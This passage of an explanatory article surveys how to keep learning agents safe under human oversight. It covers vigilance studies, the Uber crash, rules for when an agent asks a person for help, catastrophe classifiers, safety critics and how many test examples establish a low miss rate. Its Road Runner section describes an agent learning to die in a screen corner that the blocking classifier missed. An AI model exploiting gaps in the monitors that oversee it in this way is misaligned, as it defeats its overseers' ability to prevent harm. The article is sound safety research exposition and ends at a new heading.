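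In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. Breaks should help someone whose mind wanders, while someone who has stopped expecting targets needs to see more of them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried the second remedy by adding 50 trials with planted targets to 250 ordinary ones and telling participants after each of these that a target had been present. Participants found more of the real targets, but the benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. Airports already insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images, and a developer could similarly insert staged dangerous proposals, which the software would discard whatever the overseer decided. At the experiment's ratio, this would add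 20% to her work, and it would do little to help her catch kinds of catastrophe that nobody had thought to stage.

The strongest evidence that vigilance need not decline comes from breast cancer screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women. The share of cancers they found did not change over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. These experts chose their own pace and breaks, whereas the dots in the laboratory tests kept moving. An overseer can work much as the experts did if the environment pauses until she decides, which is a good reason to accept the delay. But a steady miss rate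 can still be too high for a veto. Screening found cancer in 8,761 women, and symptoms led to a diagnosis in about 2,000 more within three years, although some of those cancers may not have been visible at screening.

### The Uber test-vehicle crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

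The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. It had also designed its own system to delay hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, partly so that the operator could take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and probably could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

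The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, for rarely checking on its operators, and for failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that seldom fails. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode. The investigators ruled out fatigue, and she had driven for only about 45 minutes of her shift, so a tighter limit on time at the wheel would probably not have prevented the crash. Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rule in the previous year, even though it rarely reviewed its in-car videos. People who approve a coding agent's actions one after another can become complacent in the same way.

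Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, but it still employed 254 operators for 40 cars in Tempe, more than six per car. When testing resumed, Uber put a second person back in every car, installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Under these rules, the 2,667 hours of watching for the careful Pong agent would fill 667 shifts and, with two people present, take more than 5,300 hours of paid work.

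## Deciding when to call the person

An overseer who watches every step spends nearly all her time on harmless actions, and she becomes less attentive as a result. The system could instead run unattended and ask for her decision only in states that look unfamiliar or risky. This saves time, because she judges fewer observations for each catastrophe she sees. It should also make her more reliable, because a larger share of the cases she sees are dangerous. The careful Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations. If a query rule called her for 1% of observations, including every dangerous one, about one in 1,000 of the observations she judged would be dangerous.

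The hard part of designing a rule for when to call the overseer is covering every dangerous action. If the rule misses one, nobody reviews it. If the rule misses 2% of dangerous actions and the overseer misses 1% of those she sees, about 3% get through. A developer can also measure the rule's misses only for kinds of catastrophe that somebody has already thought of. A rule trained on a robot's collisions with furniture may not react when the robot first reaches towards a hot stove.

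### Why an agent has to keep asking

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with an example called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent can't tell which is which. It can't learn by trying one, because either choice is irreversible, but it can solve the problem by asking a single question of someone who knows the answer.

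In the theory, this person is a mentor, who shows the action she would take herself rather than judging the agent's proposal as an overseer with a veto does. One reason to prefer a mentor, from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), is that a person may fail to recognise that a complicated sequence of actions ends in disaster, even though she would never carry it out herself.

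Plaut and colleagues (2024) measure safety by the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, which is the product of the probabilities of avoiding it at each step. The agent's regret is the gap between its own probability and the mentor's. Small risks add up over a long run, so a low average risk is not enough, and the total extra risk has to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

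Their first theorem shows that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, then in the worst case the regret approaches 1, meaning the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk. Knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in any section where it has never asked.

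Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. The agent never asks in at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. In a typical version of the construction, each wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

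### Following a default learner and asking when far from past states

This construction works because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove a positive result for mentors whose policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes did no harm. One measure of such a class is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which its policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than x metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for a distant obstacle but not for a near one. In the negative example, the dimension grows with the number of sections. A finite VC dimension is enough for the positive result if the situations arise with some randomness. If an adversary can choose them exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension,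 which is a stricter condition.

The agent also needs a way to apply an answer beyond the exact state in which it asked. For this, the theory assumes local generalization: an action that the mentor recommends in one state is nearly as safe as her own choice in a similar state. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state s, and let πᵐ(s) be the mentor's action there. Then for any two states s and s′,

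|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

where L limits how quickly the risk can grow with the distance between the states. In the example that Plaut and colleagues give, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a suitable description of the two cases would have to place them far apart. The edge of the forbidden zone in Pong is a jump like this. Measured by the height of the paddle alone, L would be very large, and the safety guarantee weakens in proportion to L.

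The algorithm itself is simple. At each step:

1. A default learner, which would perform well if no mistake were catastrophic, proposes an action.
2. The agent measures the distance from its present state to the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, copies her action and stores her answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

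The agent also queries the mentor at random from time to time, because the default learner needs her answers to improve.

The proof limits both the number of mistakes and the risk each one adds. The default learner disagrees with the mentor at most R times. If the agent acts alone when they disagree, the mentor has already recommended the agent's action in a state at most ε away, so the mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. The total extra risk is therefore at most LεR. A smaller ε reduces the risk each mistake can add but leaves more states unfamiliar, so the agent asks the mentor more often. In the follow-up, Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. Both the total extra risk and the share of steps with a query then go to zero as T grows.

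The 2024 paper covers only avoiding catastrophe and leaves high reward as an open problem. The follow-up proves that an agent of this kind also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even in environments with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. The proof compares the agent with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point, so if the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, every later step counts against the agent.

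The argument from safety to reward relies on the agent learning only from the mentor's answers and never observing risks or rewards. The agent's behaviour therefore doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and the safety guarantee holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. One possible definition is ending up in states that the mentor would rarely reach. An agent that is safe under all such definitions must visit much the same states as the mentor, so it collects similar reward to the mentor.

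### How many queries the theorem allows

According to the follow-up's main theorem, the expected number of queries is at most of the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ])

Here d is the VC dimension, σ measures how random the situations are, and D is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits. The power of T is below 1, so the share of steps with a query does fall to zero. But it falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is extremely slow when n is large. Leaving out the factor in brackets and any constants gives these figures:

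| State dimensions (n) | Queries in a million steps | Share of steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

At the Pong overseer's pace of 0.8 seconds per decision, judging all million steps would take 222 hours. Judging only the steps the agent asks about would take 7 hours in one dimension, but 119 hours in ten. Ten dimensions is not many, since a drone's position, orientation and velocities take 12 numbers to describe. The omitted factor can lengthen these times, since the term Dⁿ is about 1,000 when D = 2 and n = 10. The bound on the extra risk of catastrophe shrinks at the same slow rate as the share of queries, so it offers little assurance after a million steps in ten dimensions.

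These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need far fewer queries. They also improve on the 2024 paper's bound of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which allows 100,000 queries in the one-dimensional case. Plaut and colleagues describe their own bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large n, because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with questions. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded mentor decisions to start from, which in practice would mean collecting demonstrations before training.

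### Asking on the basis of beliefs about the world

Two earlier approaches use Bayesian beliefs instead of distances between states. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If not, it lets the mentor decide. The mentor must never enter a trap, a state that permanently destroys value, and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. Any action the mentor might take is then safe, and the agent can eventually outperform the mentor.

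Kosoy's bound on the number of queries grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), where γ is the discount factor. For an agent that looks about a million steps ahead, this factor is about 32. But the bound also grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With a thousand hypotheses, this second factor is more than 30,000, and the product of the two is about a million, as large as the number of steps.

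Cohen and Hutter deal most directly with new kinds of catastrophe. Their agent keeps its most probable models of the world, just enough of them to account for a fixed share β of its belief, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and asks if she would do better under those models by more than a random margin. It also asks when every available policy has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks goes to zero.

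The safety theorem covers any event E that has not yet happened, including one the designers cannot describe, as long as a program within certain limits of time and memory could detect it. The true model of the world has a twin that makes the same predictions until E occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations cannot rule out the twin without also ruling out the true model until E happens. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the twin among the models it considers, so the worst-case value of causing E is zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or asks the mentor.

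The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the agent's initial belief in the twin. If that belief is one in a billion, 1 − β must be at most 10⁻¹¹ to guarantee protection with 99% probability. A developer can't work out the required β for a catastrophe she can't describe, because she doesn't know the agent's initial belief in its twin. The agent is also intractable to compute except for very simple sets of models, and the theory doesn't establish how quickly the queries decline.

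| | World | Mentor | Queries | Long-run reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Finitely many states; the truth is on a finite list of hypotheses | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Order (1 − γ)^(−1/4), and more with more hypotheses | Approaches the best possible |
| Cohen and Hutter | The true model is in a countable set | Her policy is in a countable set | Probability goes to zero at an unknown rate | At least the mentor's |
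| Plaut and colleagues, follow-up | Infinitely many states, with local generalization | Her policy is in a known, learnable class | Order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Approaches the mentor's |

### Novelty and risk in robot learning

Robotics researchers use rougher rules that run on real machines. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) train a robot to imitate a person and let it hand control to the person when its state is novel or risky. To measure novelty, they train several copies of the policy on different samples of the person's demonstrations and see how much the copies disagree about the next action. To measure risk, they train a separate network to estimate the robot's chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less, and subtract that estimate from 1. The risk measure catches familiar but delicate moments, such as threading a ring over a peg, when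 the copies may agree but the robot may still fail.

The person sets a budget for calls, such as 1% of steps. ThriftyDAgger then sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited so far lie above it. The robot takes back control when its own choice is close to the person's and its estimated risk is below the median.

The researchers tested this on a simulated ring-and-peg task, starting from 30 demonstrations. In the comparison method in the second row, a person watches throughout and decides when to take over. The counts of takeovers and human actions are averages per successful training episode.

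| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Successes without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation without interventions | – | – | 24 of 100 |
| Person decides when to take over | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty rule | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the risk rule | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than the human-controlled method did, but made her steer about twice as much. It still required less attention, because it left her free for about 60 of the 104 steps in an average episode, while the human-controlled method required her to watch all 117. With help available after training, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. On a physical surgical robot that had to route a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 trials and the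 human-controlled method in 10 of 15, a difference too small to show which is better.

The advantage was larger when one person supervised several robots. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 when the participants had to watch all three and decide for themselves when to intervene. Participants using ThriftyDAgger also had time for a card-matching game between requests.

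However, ThriftyDAgger has two weaknesses as protection against catastrophe. Its budget reflects how much time the person has, not how dangerous the task is. If 5% of states are dangerous, thresholds set to call the person in 1% of states will let the robot act alone in many of the dangerous ones. It also measures risk as the chance of failing at the task, but a robot can complete a task and still break something along the way.

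Disagreement between copies can miss danger too. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows a case from a driving simulator in which the car in front suddenly turns right. A human expert wanted to intervene, but the uncertainty measure did not trigger a request for help before the safety violation. Later in training, it triggered one on a curve that the agent could already handle. The paper's method learns from a person's earlier interventions to predict where that person would step in, and Cai, Peng and Zhou report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. The method resembles the handover in the Atari experiments because a person must first watch constantly to provide those interventions.

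Agents may also have to decide when to ask an expert for help without having practised with one. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this problem in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. Training helps where practice is possible. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved language-model agents' judgement about when to ask.

### Finding the point of no return

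Some questions for the person can wait until after a run. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that get stuck, for example by pushing an object off the table, and need a person to reset them. Its method, PAINT, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the robot can still recover from its current state, and the robot calls for a reset when that probability falls below 0.5. When the person comes to reset the robot, she also labels the states it has visited since the previous reset.

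Once the robot enters a state it cannot recover from, every later state in that run is also unrecoverable. Each run therefore has at most one point of no return, which the person can find by binary search. She first judges the state in the middle of the run. If it is recoverable, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. A run of 100,000 steps needs about 17 answers instead of a label for every state. The labels train the classifier, and the learning algorithm gives every action that leads to an unrecoverable state a lower value than any other outcome could have.

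In a simulated maze with trenches, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states, while earlier safe-learning methods needed one for every state. For a simulated running robot that could flip onto its back, it needed about 8,700 labels instead of 3 million, and about 750 resets. In two object-handling tasks, it needed 80 and 124 resets, about one for every 25,000 steps, and the resets became less frequent as training went on.

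PAINT saves so much of the person's attention because it calls her after the damage is done. It is therefore suitable only for damage she can undo, such as a fallen mug, and not for a pedestrian's death. For irreversible harm, the binary search is still useful on recordings from a simulator or a sandbox, where it finds the last moment at which a veto would have helped. The answers it relies on have to be accurate, since one mistake at the first midpoint can mislabel up to half of the run.

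Xie and colleagues acknowledge that PAINT can fail when a new kind of unrecoverable state first appears late in training. The classifier may label the state recoverable, leaving the robot stuck without calling for help. In their setting this wastes time, but the same error in a rule for deciding when to ask a human for a veto would let a catastrophe happen.

### Which assumptions a developer can test

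Some of these methods' assumptions are easy to check. Logs record how often the system calls the person. In the peg task, ThriftyDAgger triggered on novelty in 1.15% of steps and on risk in 0.79%, close to its target of 1% for each. A second expert can review a sample of the mentor's answers. A developer can test whether supposedly unrecoverable states are unrecoverable by trying to get out of them in a simulator. She can also test the query rule by staging known dangers. If she stages 3,000 cases and the rule calls the person in all of them, its miss rate for cases like these is probably below 0.1%.

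Local generalization is easier to disprove than to confirm. A developer can search for pairs of similar states in which the mentor's answer for one would be dangerous in the other. Any such pair shows that the agent's measure of similarity is unsafe, but a search that finds none proves little, because the dangerous pairs may involve states that nobody has visited.

The person has to take the methods' other assumptions on trust. The Bayesian methods assume that the agent's candidate models of the world include the true one. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues assumes that the agent knows which class of policies the mentor's policy belongs to and can measure distances between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this perfect measurement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

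Random checks are the only test that doesn't require knowing the danger in advance. The person reviews a sample of the steps on which the rule didn't call her. But if one such step in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including one. A query rule can therefore replace constant watching where a person can repair the damage from a missed call, but elsewhere something else has to check the actions that the rule lets pass.

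## Training a classifier to take over from the person

A rule that decides when to call the person leaves some actions unchecked. A catastrophe classifier can check every action at full speed, but it has to be nearly as reliable as the person it replaces. In the Atari experiments, the classifier was reliable enough in Pong but failed in Road Runner, and the same failure could affect any agent trained with a fixed classifier.

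### Collecting labels and balancing them

The labels should record only danger, but people who supervise robots also intervene for other reasons. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it trained, and they tended to intervene when it stopped making progress. The actions they substituted were better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A classifier trained on such interventions would learn to block unproductive actions as well as dangerous ones. The Atari overseers avoided this problem by agreeing in advance which events to block.

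Dangerous actions are also rare. In Pong, a classifier that labeled everything safe would have been right 99.4% of the time. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues gave catastrophes and harmless observations equal total weight in training. At Pong's ratio, one catastrophe would count as much as 165 harmless observations, so a wrong label on a catastrophe would do 165 times as much damage as one on a harmless observation.

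The classifier was a small neural network that received the game image and the agent's proposed action. Its image was 105 by 80 pixels in colour, while the Pong agent's was 42 by 42 in grey. The network had no pooling layers, which reduce the computation needed for image recognition but discard exact positions, such as the height of the Pong paddle.

A classifier that keeps learning after the handover can forget how to recognize danger, just as an agent can. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a danger predictor alongside a simulated four-legged robot. As the robot improved, new data contained fewer falls, so they stored the unsafe examples separately and drew 80% of each training batch from them.

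### Setting the threshold

The classifier scores each action between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the task. Most mistakes during tuning are then false alarms. The final threshold may not give the best accuracy, because accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

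In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show that setting a threshold too high can be much worse than setting it too low. They built a safety filter for a simulated car from recordings that contained no failures. The filter treated a situation as unsafe if its uncertainty about what would happen next exceeded a threshold, which they chose using held-out data. At that threshold, it recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3, it recognised 96% of unsafe states and 85% of safe ones.

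### The Road Runner failure

In Road Runner, the classifier was meant to stop the agent from losing a life on Level 1. Players usually lose a life by touching the coyote, which they can easily avoid by running away. But learning agents often discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of Level 1, which earns them more points than moving on if they have not yet mastered Level 2.

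The first classifier that Saunders and colleagues describe blocked the usual version of this trick, and for a long time deaths were rare. But after 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had found another version, in which it moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote to kill it. The top of the screen looks different from the rest, which is presumably why the classifier did not recognise the danger. By then the agent had played 800 times as many frames as the 20,000 used to train the classifier.

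In Road Runner, correcting the labels and retraining the classifier cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few wrong labels can matter because a classifier has so few dangerous examples to learn from. In Pong, six wrong labels among the 120 catastrophes would have been 5% of the class. Some of the improvement in Road Runner may have been luck, since a retrained network makes different errors and the agent may not have found the new ones. Even at the lower rate, the agent would die 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

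### How training finds the classifier's errors

The agent receives a penalty only when the classifier blocks an action. If the classifier misses a fatal action, the agent dies without a penalty and keeps any points that the death brings. Training makes rewarded actions more frequent and penalized ones less frequent, so it favours the deaths that the classifier misses.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways for the agent to die and the classifier recognises all but two, so its miss rate in a test is 0.2%. As training continues, the agent stops attempting the 998 that bring a penalty. If the other two earn points, it attempts them more and more often. Eventually they make up nearly all of its dangerous proposals, and the miss rate approaches 100% even though the classifier has not changed.

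The agent doesn't need to intend this or to know that a classifier exists. Saunders and colleagues describe it as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Their Road Runner run also contains evidence that the agent settled on one error because it raised the score. The death rate spiked a few times before the agent found the corner, so it had already come across other errors, but its score fell during those spikes and they did not last.

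If the software can detect a catastrophe after it happens, as a game can detect a lost life, a penalty for catastrophes the classifier misses would remove the agent's incentive to cause them. The agent would still have to cause each new kind at least once to learn to avoid it, and it could later forget the penalty.

### Testing the Pong classifier on other agents

The Pong classifier prevented catastrophes with every other agent that Saunders and colleagues tried. The hardest test was the agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it still mastered Pong without a catastrophe.

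This test shows that the classifier can withstand frequent attempts to enter the zone, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier can withstand a long search for its errors. Ordinary Pong gives no points for entering the zone, so an agent that got past the classifier would have gained nothing, whereas the Road Runner agent gained points each time it did so. The paddle can also enter the zone in only a few ways, which made the classifier's task easier.

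### Labels from a planning agent

The quality of a classifier also depends on which agent produced its training examples. In their grid world with water, Prakash and colleagues compared classifiers trained on examples from a planning agent and from a model-free one. Recall is the share of dangerous actions the classifier catches, or 1 minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

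| Labelled steps | Planning: accuracy | Planning: recall | Planning: false alarms | Model-free: accuracy | Model-free: recall | Model-free: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 100% | 44% | 57% | 98% | 81% |
| 750 | 85% | 92% | 22% | 55% | 100% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 100% | 21% | 78% | 96% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 86% | 100% | 28% |

After 750 labelled steps, the model-free agent's classifier caught every dangerous action in the test, but this means little because it also blocked 88% of the harmless ones. About half of the test examples were dangerous, so the false alarms look less serious than they would be in practice. In Pong, where there were 165 harmless observations for each catastrophe, even a 21% false-alarm rate would mean about 35 unnecessary blocks for each necessary one.

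The classifiers' good test results did not carry over to training. Prakash and colleagues used the classifiers trained on 1,000 labelled steps to block the agents' dangerous moves. The model-free agent entered the water 188 times without a classifier and 157 times with one. If it had proposed the same number of dangerous moves in both cases, a recall of 96% would have left only about eight accidents. A blocked agent may survive longer and so propose a larger number of dangerous moves, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Prakash and colleagues note that training a classifier for states the agent has never encountered is very hard.

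The planning agent did better, with 100 accidents without the classifier and 22 with it. In a smaller grid with fire instead of water, the classifier reduced accidents from 162 to 54 for the model-free agent and from 49 to 7 for the planning agent. But in both grids the person had watched for only 25 of 1,200 episodes. After the first 200 episodes, a model-free policy that started from the planner's successful runs took over from the planner, so for most of training the classifier was guarding a different agent from the one it had learned from.

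### Safety critics

A catastrophe classifier that copies the overseer evaluates one action at a time. A safety critic instead estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later, so it can also detect catastrophes that a last-moment block would not prevent. The second network that Lipton and colleagues used to penalize their agent is an early example. They found that it had to predict catastrophes far enough ahead, because otherwise it covered only states in which the catastrophe was already inevitable.

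*Recovery RL* (2020) combined such a prediction with a way of preventing the failure. It learned about dangerous areas from recorded data before the agent started training, and a separate recovery policy took control when a violation was likely. The critic estimates

Q_safe(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 if the agent violates the safety rule now and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. With γ = 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen in five steps gives a value of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. *Recovery RL* reports a trade-off between violations and successes that was 2 to 20 times better than that of earlier methods in simulation, and three times better on a physical robot.

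A critic can also underestimate danger in situations it has rarely seen. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues therefore trained their critic to err toward overestimating danger. They also proved an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at each round of training, which limits the number of catastrophes but doesn't rule them out.

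A critic learns from examples of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) compares training the critic in advance with training it alongside the agent in a simulated driving task. The critic trained in advance allowed almost no violations. The one trained alongside the agent cut violations by 87% compared with one other method and 83% compared with another, but some violations had to occur for it to learn from.

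A person can supply examples of failure by staging them. In *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), an operator steered a robot arm into the kinds of failure it was likely to cause, and also demonstrated the task and how to recover from near-failures. All of this took 30 to 60 minutes per task. The researchers then froze the critic and the recovery policy while the robot trained for 50 episodes, and failures fell by 73% on average. They could stage breakages safely because the objects only counted as fragile for the experiment, but nobody could collect examples of real injuries this way.

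Their critic used a learned model to simulate the next few steps. In simulated tasks, replacing this critic with the simpler one from *Recovery RL* raised the number of failures by 14% to 92%. But even with their critic, between 879 and 3,393 episodes per task ended in failure over a million steps of training. Critics like this save a person from repairing many failures, but they are far too unreliable to use where even one failure would be catastrophic.

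Ju and colleagues got the best results with a critic that looked half a second ahead. When they doubled this to one second, the critic was harder to train and became too cautious on unfamiliar ground, which lowered the robot's performance.

### Bringing the person back

The classifier becomes less reliable when the agent visits states unlike those in its training data. Saunders and colleagues suggest several periods of human oversight, so that the person can label new examples as the agent's behaviour changes. They did not test this in the Atari experiments, and someone still has to decide when the person should return.

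A classifier's error rate can rise quickly in conditions it was not trained on. Ju and colleagues trained their critic on flat ground and tested it with stronger pushes. It missed 8% of unsafe episodes on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground. An earlier type of fall predictor, which they trained for comparison, missed 17% and 25%. They also report accuracies of about 60% for both predictors, which are hard to reconcile with error rates this low, so the comparison between terrains is more reliable than the exact figures.

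The classifier's confidence is a poor guide to when it needs help. Seo and colleagues trained a model to predict the consequences of a simulated car's actions, but its training data did not show the car entering one of the danger zones. For that zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so a filter that relied on this prediction would have allowed the action.

Their remedy was to train several models and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure in itself. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block out of a stack:

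| Filter | Failures | Unfinished attempts | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known dangers only | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known dangers and disagreement | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The extra caution prevented a third of the remaining failures, but the filter replaced more than a third of the robot's actions. A developer could instead call the overseer back when the models disagree, which would show her the examples that the classifier most needs. This would not reveal errors on which all the models agree.

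A fixed rule for stepping in can also become outdated as the agent improves. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) train a second agent to decide when a robot needs help, and update it throughout the robot's training. They regularly let the robot act alone for a while to see how much it has learned. On five tasks, a person had to intervene only 0.77% of the time, compared with 54% under a method in which a person made all the corrections. But letting the robot act alone is a bad test if one mistake could be irreversible. The system mainly deals with stalled progress, and a person can still override it for safety. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an earlier version, *UniIntervene*, in advance, and it cut human intervention from 34% to 15% of steps. They say people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures, which are the cases a veto is for.

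### How many examples prove a low miss rate

Before handing over, a developer needs to know how low the classifier's miss rate really is. If the true miss rate is p, the classifier has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of catching all n catastrophes in a test. When it does catch them all, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this probability is below 5%. The highest miss rate that remains possible is

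p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A perfect score on all 120 catastrophes in Pong would rule out only miss rates above 2.5%. The real limit is higher, because most of the 120 were training examples and only held-out examples count as a test. If the researchers had held back a fifth of them, the test would have contained 24 catastrophes, and a perfect score would have ruled out only miss rates above about 12%.

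How low the classifier's miss rate has to be depends on how many dangerous actions the agent will propose. The trained Pong agent would attempt about 100 catastrophes in ten million frames. A classifier with a miss rate of 2.5% would let two or three of them through, while one with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of letting any through.

The next table gives the labelling time needed to collect enough test examples, assuming the classifier misses none of them. It uses the earlier Pong figures for a new agent and a careful one.

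| Highest miss rate still possible | Catastrophes needed | Continuous labelling, new agent | Continuous labelling, careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 120 | 4.4 hours | 111 days |
| 1% | 300 | 11 hours | 278 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4.6 days | 7.6 years |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46 days | 76 years |

The 46 days of continuous labelling would take one person 138 days at eight hours a day. A single miss in the test raises the requirement from 30,000 examples to about 47,000, or 73 days of continuous labelling. In Pong, a program could check the paddle's position on every frame, so testing would need almost no human time. The table applies to dangers that only a person can recognise, which are also where a developer most needs a human veto.

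Published tests of automatic overseers can be much smaller. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), a language model looks for safety violations in text that another language model writes during training. It was about 98% accurate on 100 examples that the researchers constructed by hand. With so few examples, the true error rate could be about 6%.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the test examples are independent, but consecutive frames of a game are almost identical. If the 120 catastrophes in Pong had come from 20 episodes, and those within each episode had been near copies, they would have counted as only about 20 independent examples. The upper bound on the miss rate would then be about 15%. Seo and colleagues dealt with the same problem by counting each complete run as one data point when they set their threshold.

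The test also assumes that the agent's future proposals will resemble those it contains, and adding more examples cannot remove this assumption. In Road Runner, training changed the agent's proposals. A more demanding test is to train an agent in a simulator and reward it for catastrophes that the classifier misses. The person labels what this agent finds, and the developer retrains the classifier and repeats the search until it finds nothing new. The result still depends on how long the search lasts. The Road Runner agent needed 16 million frames to find the corner of the screen, so a shorter search could have missed it.

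## Replacing the person with a formal shield

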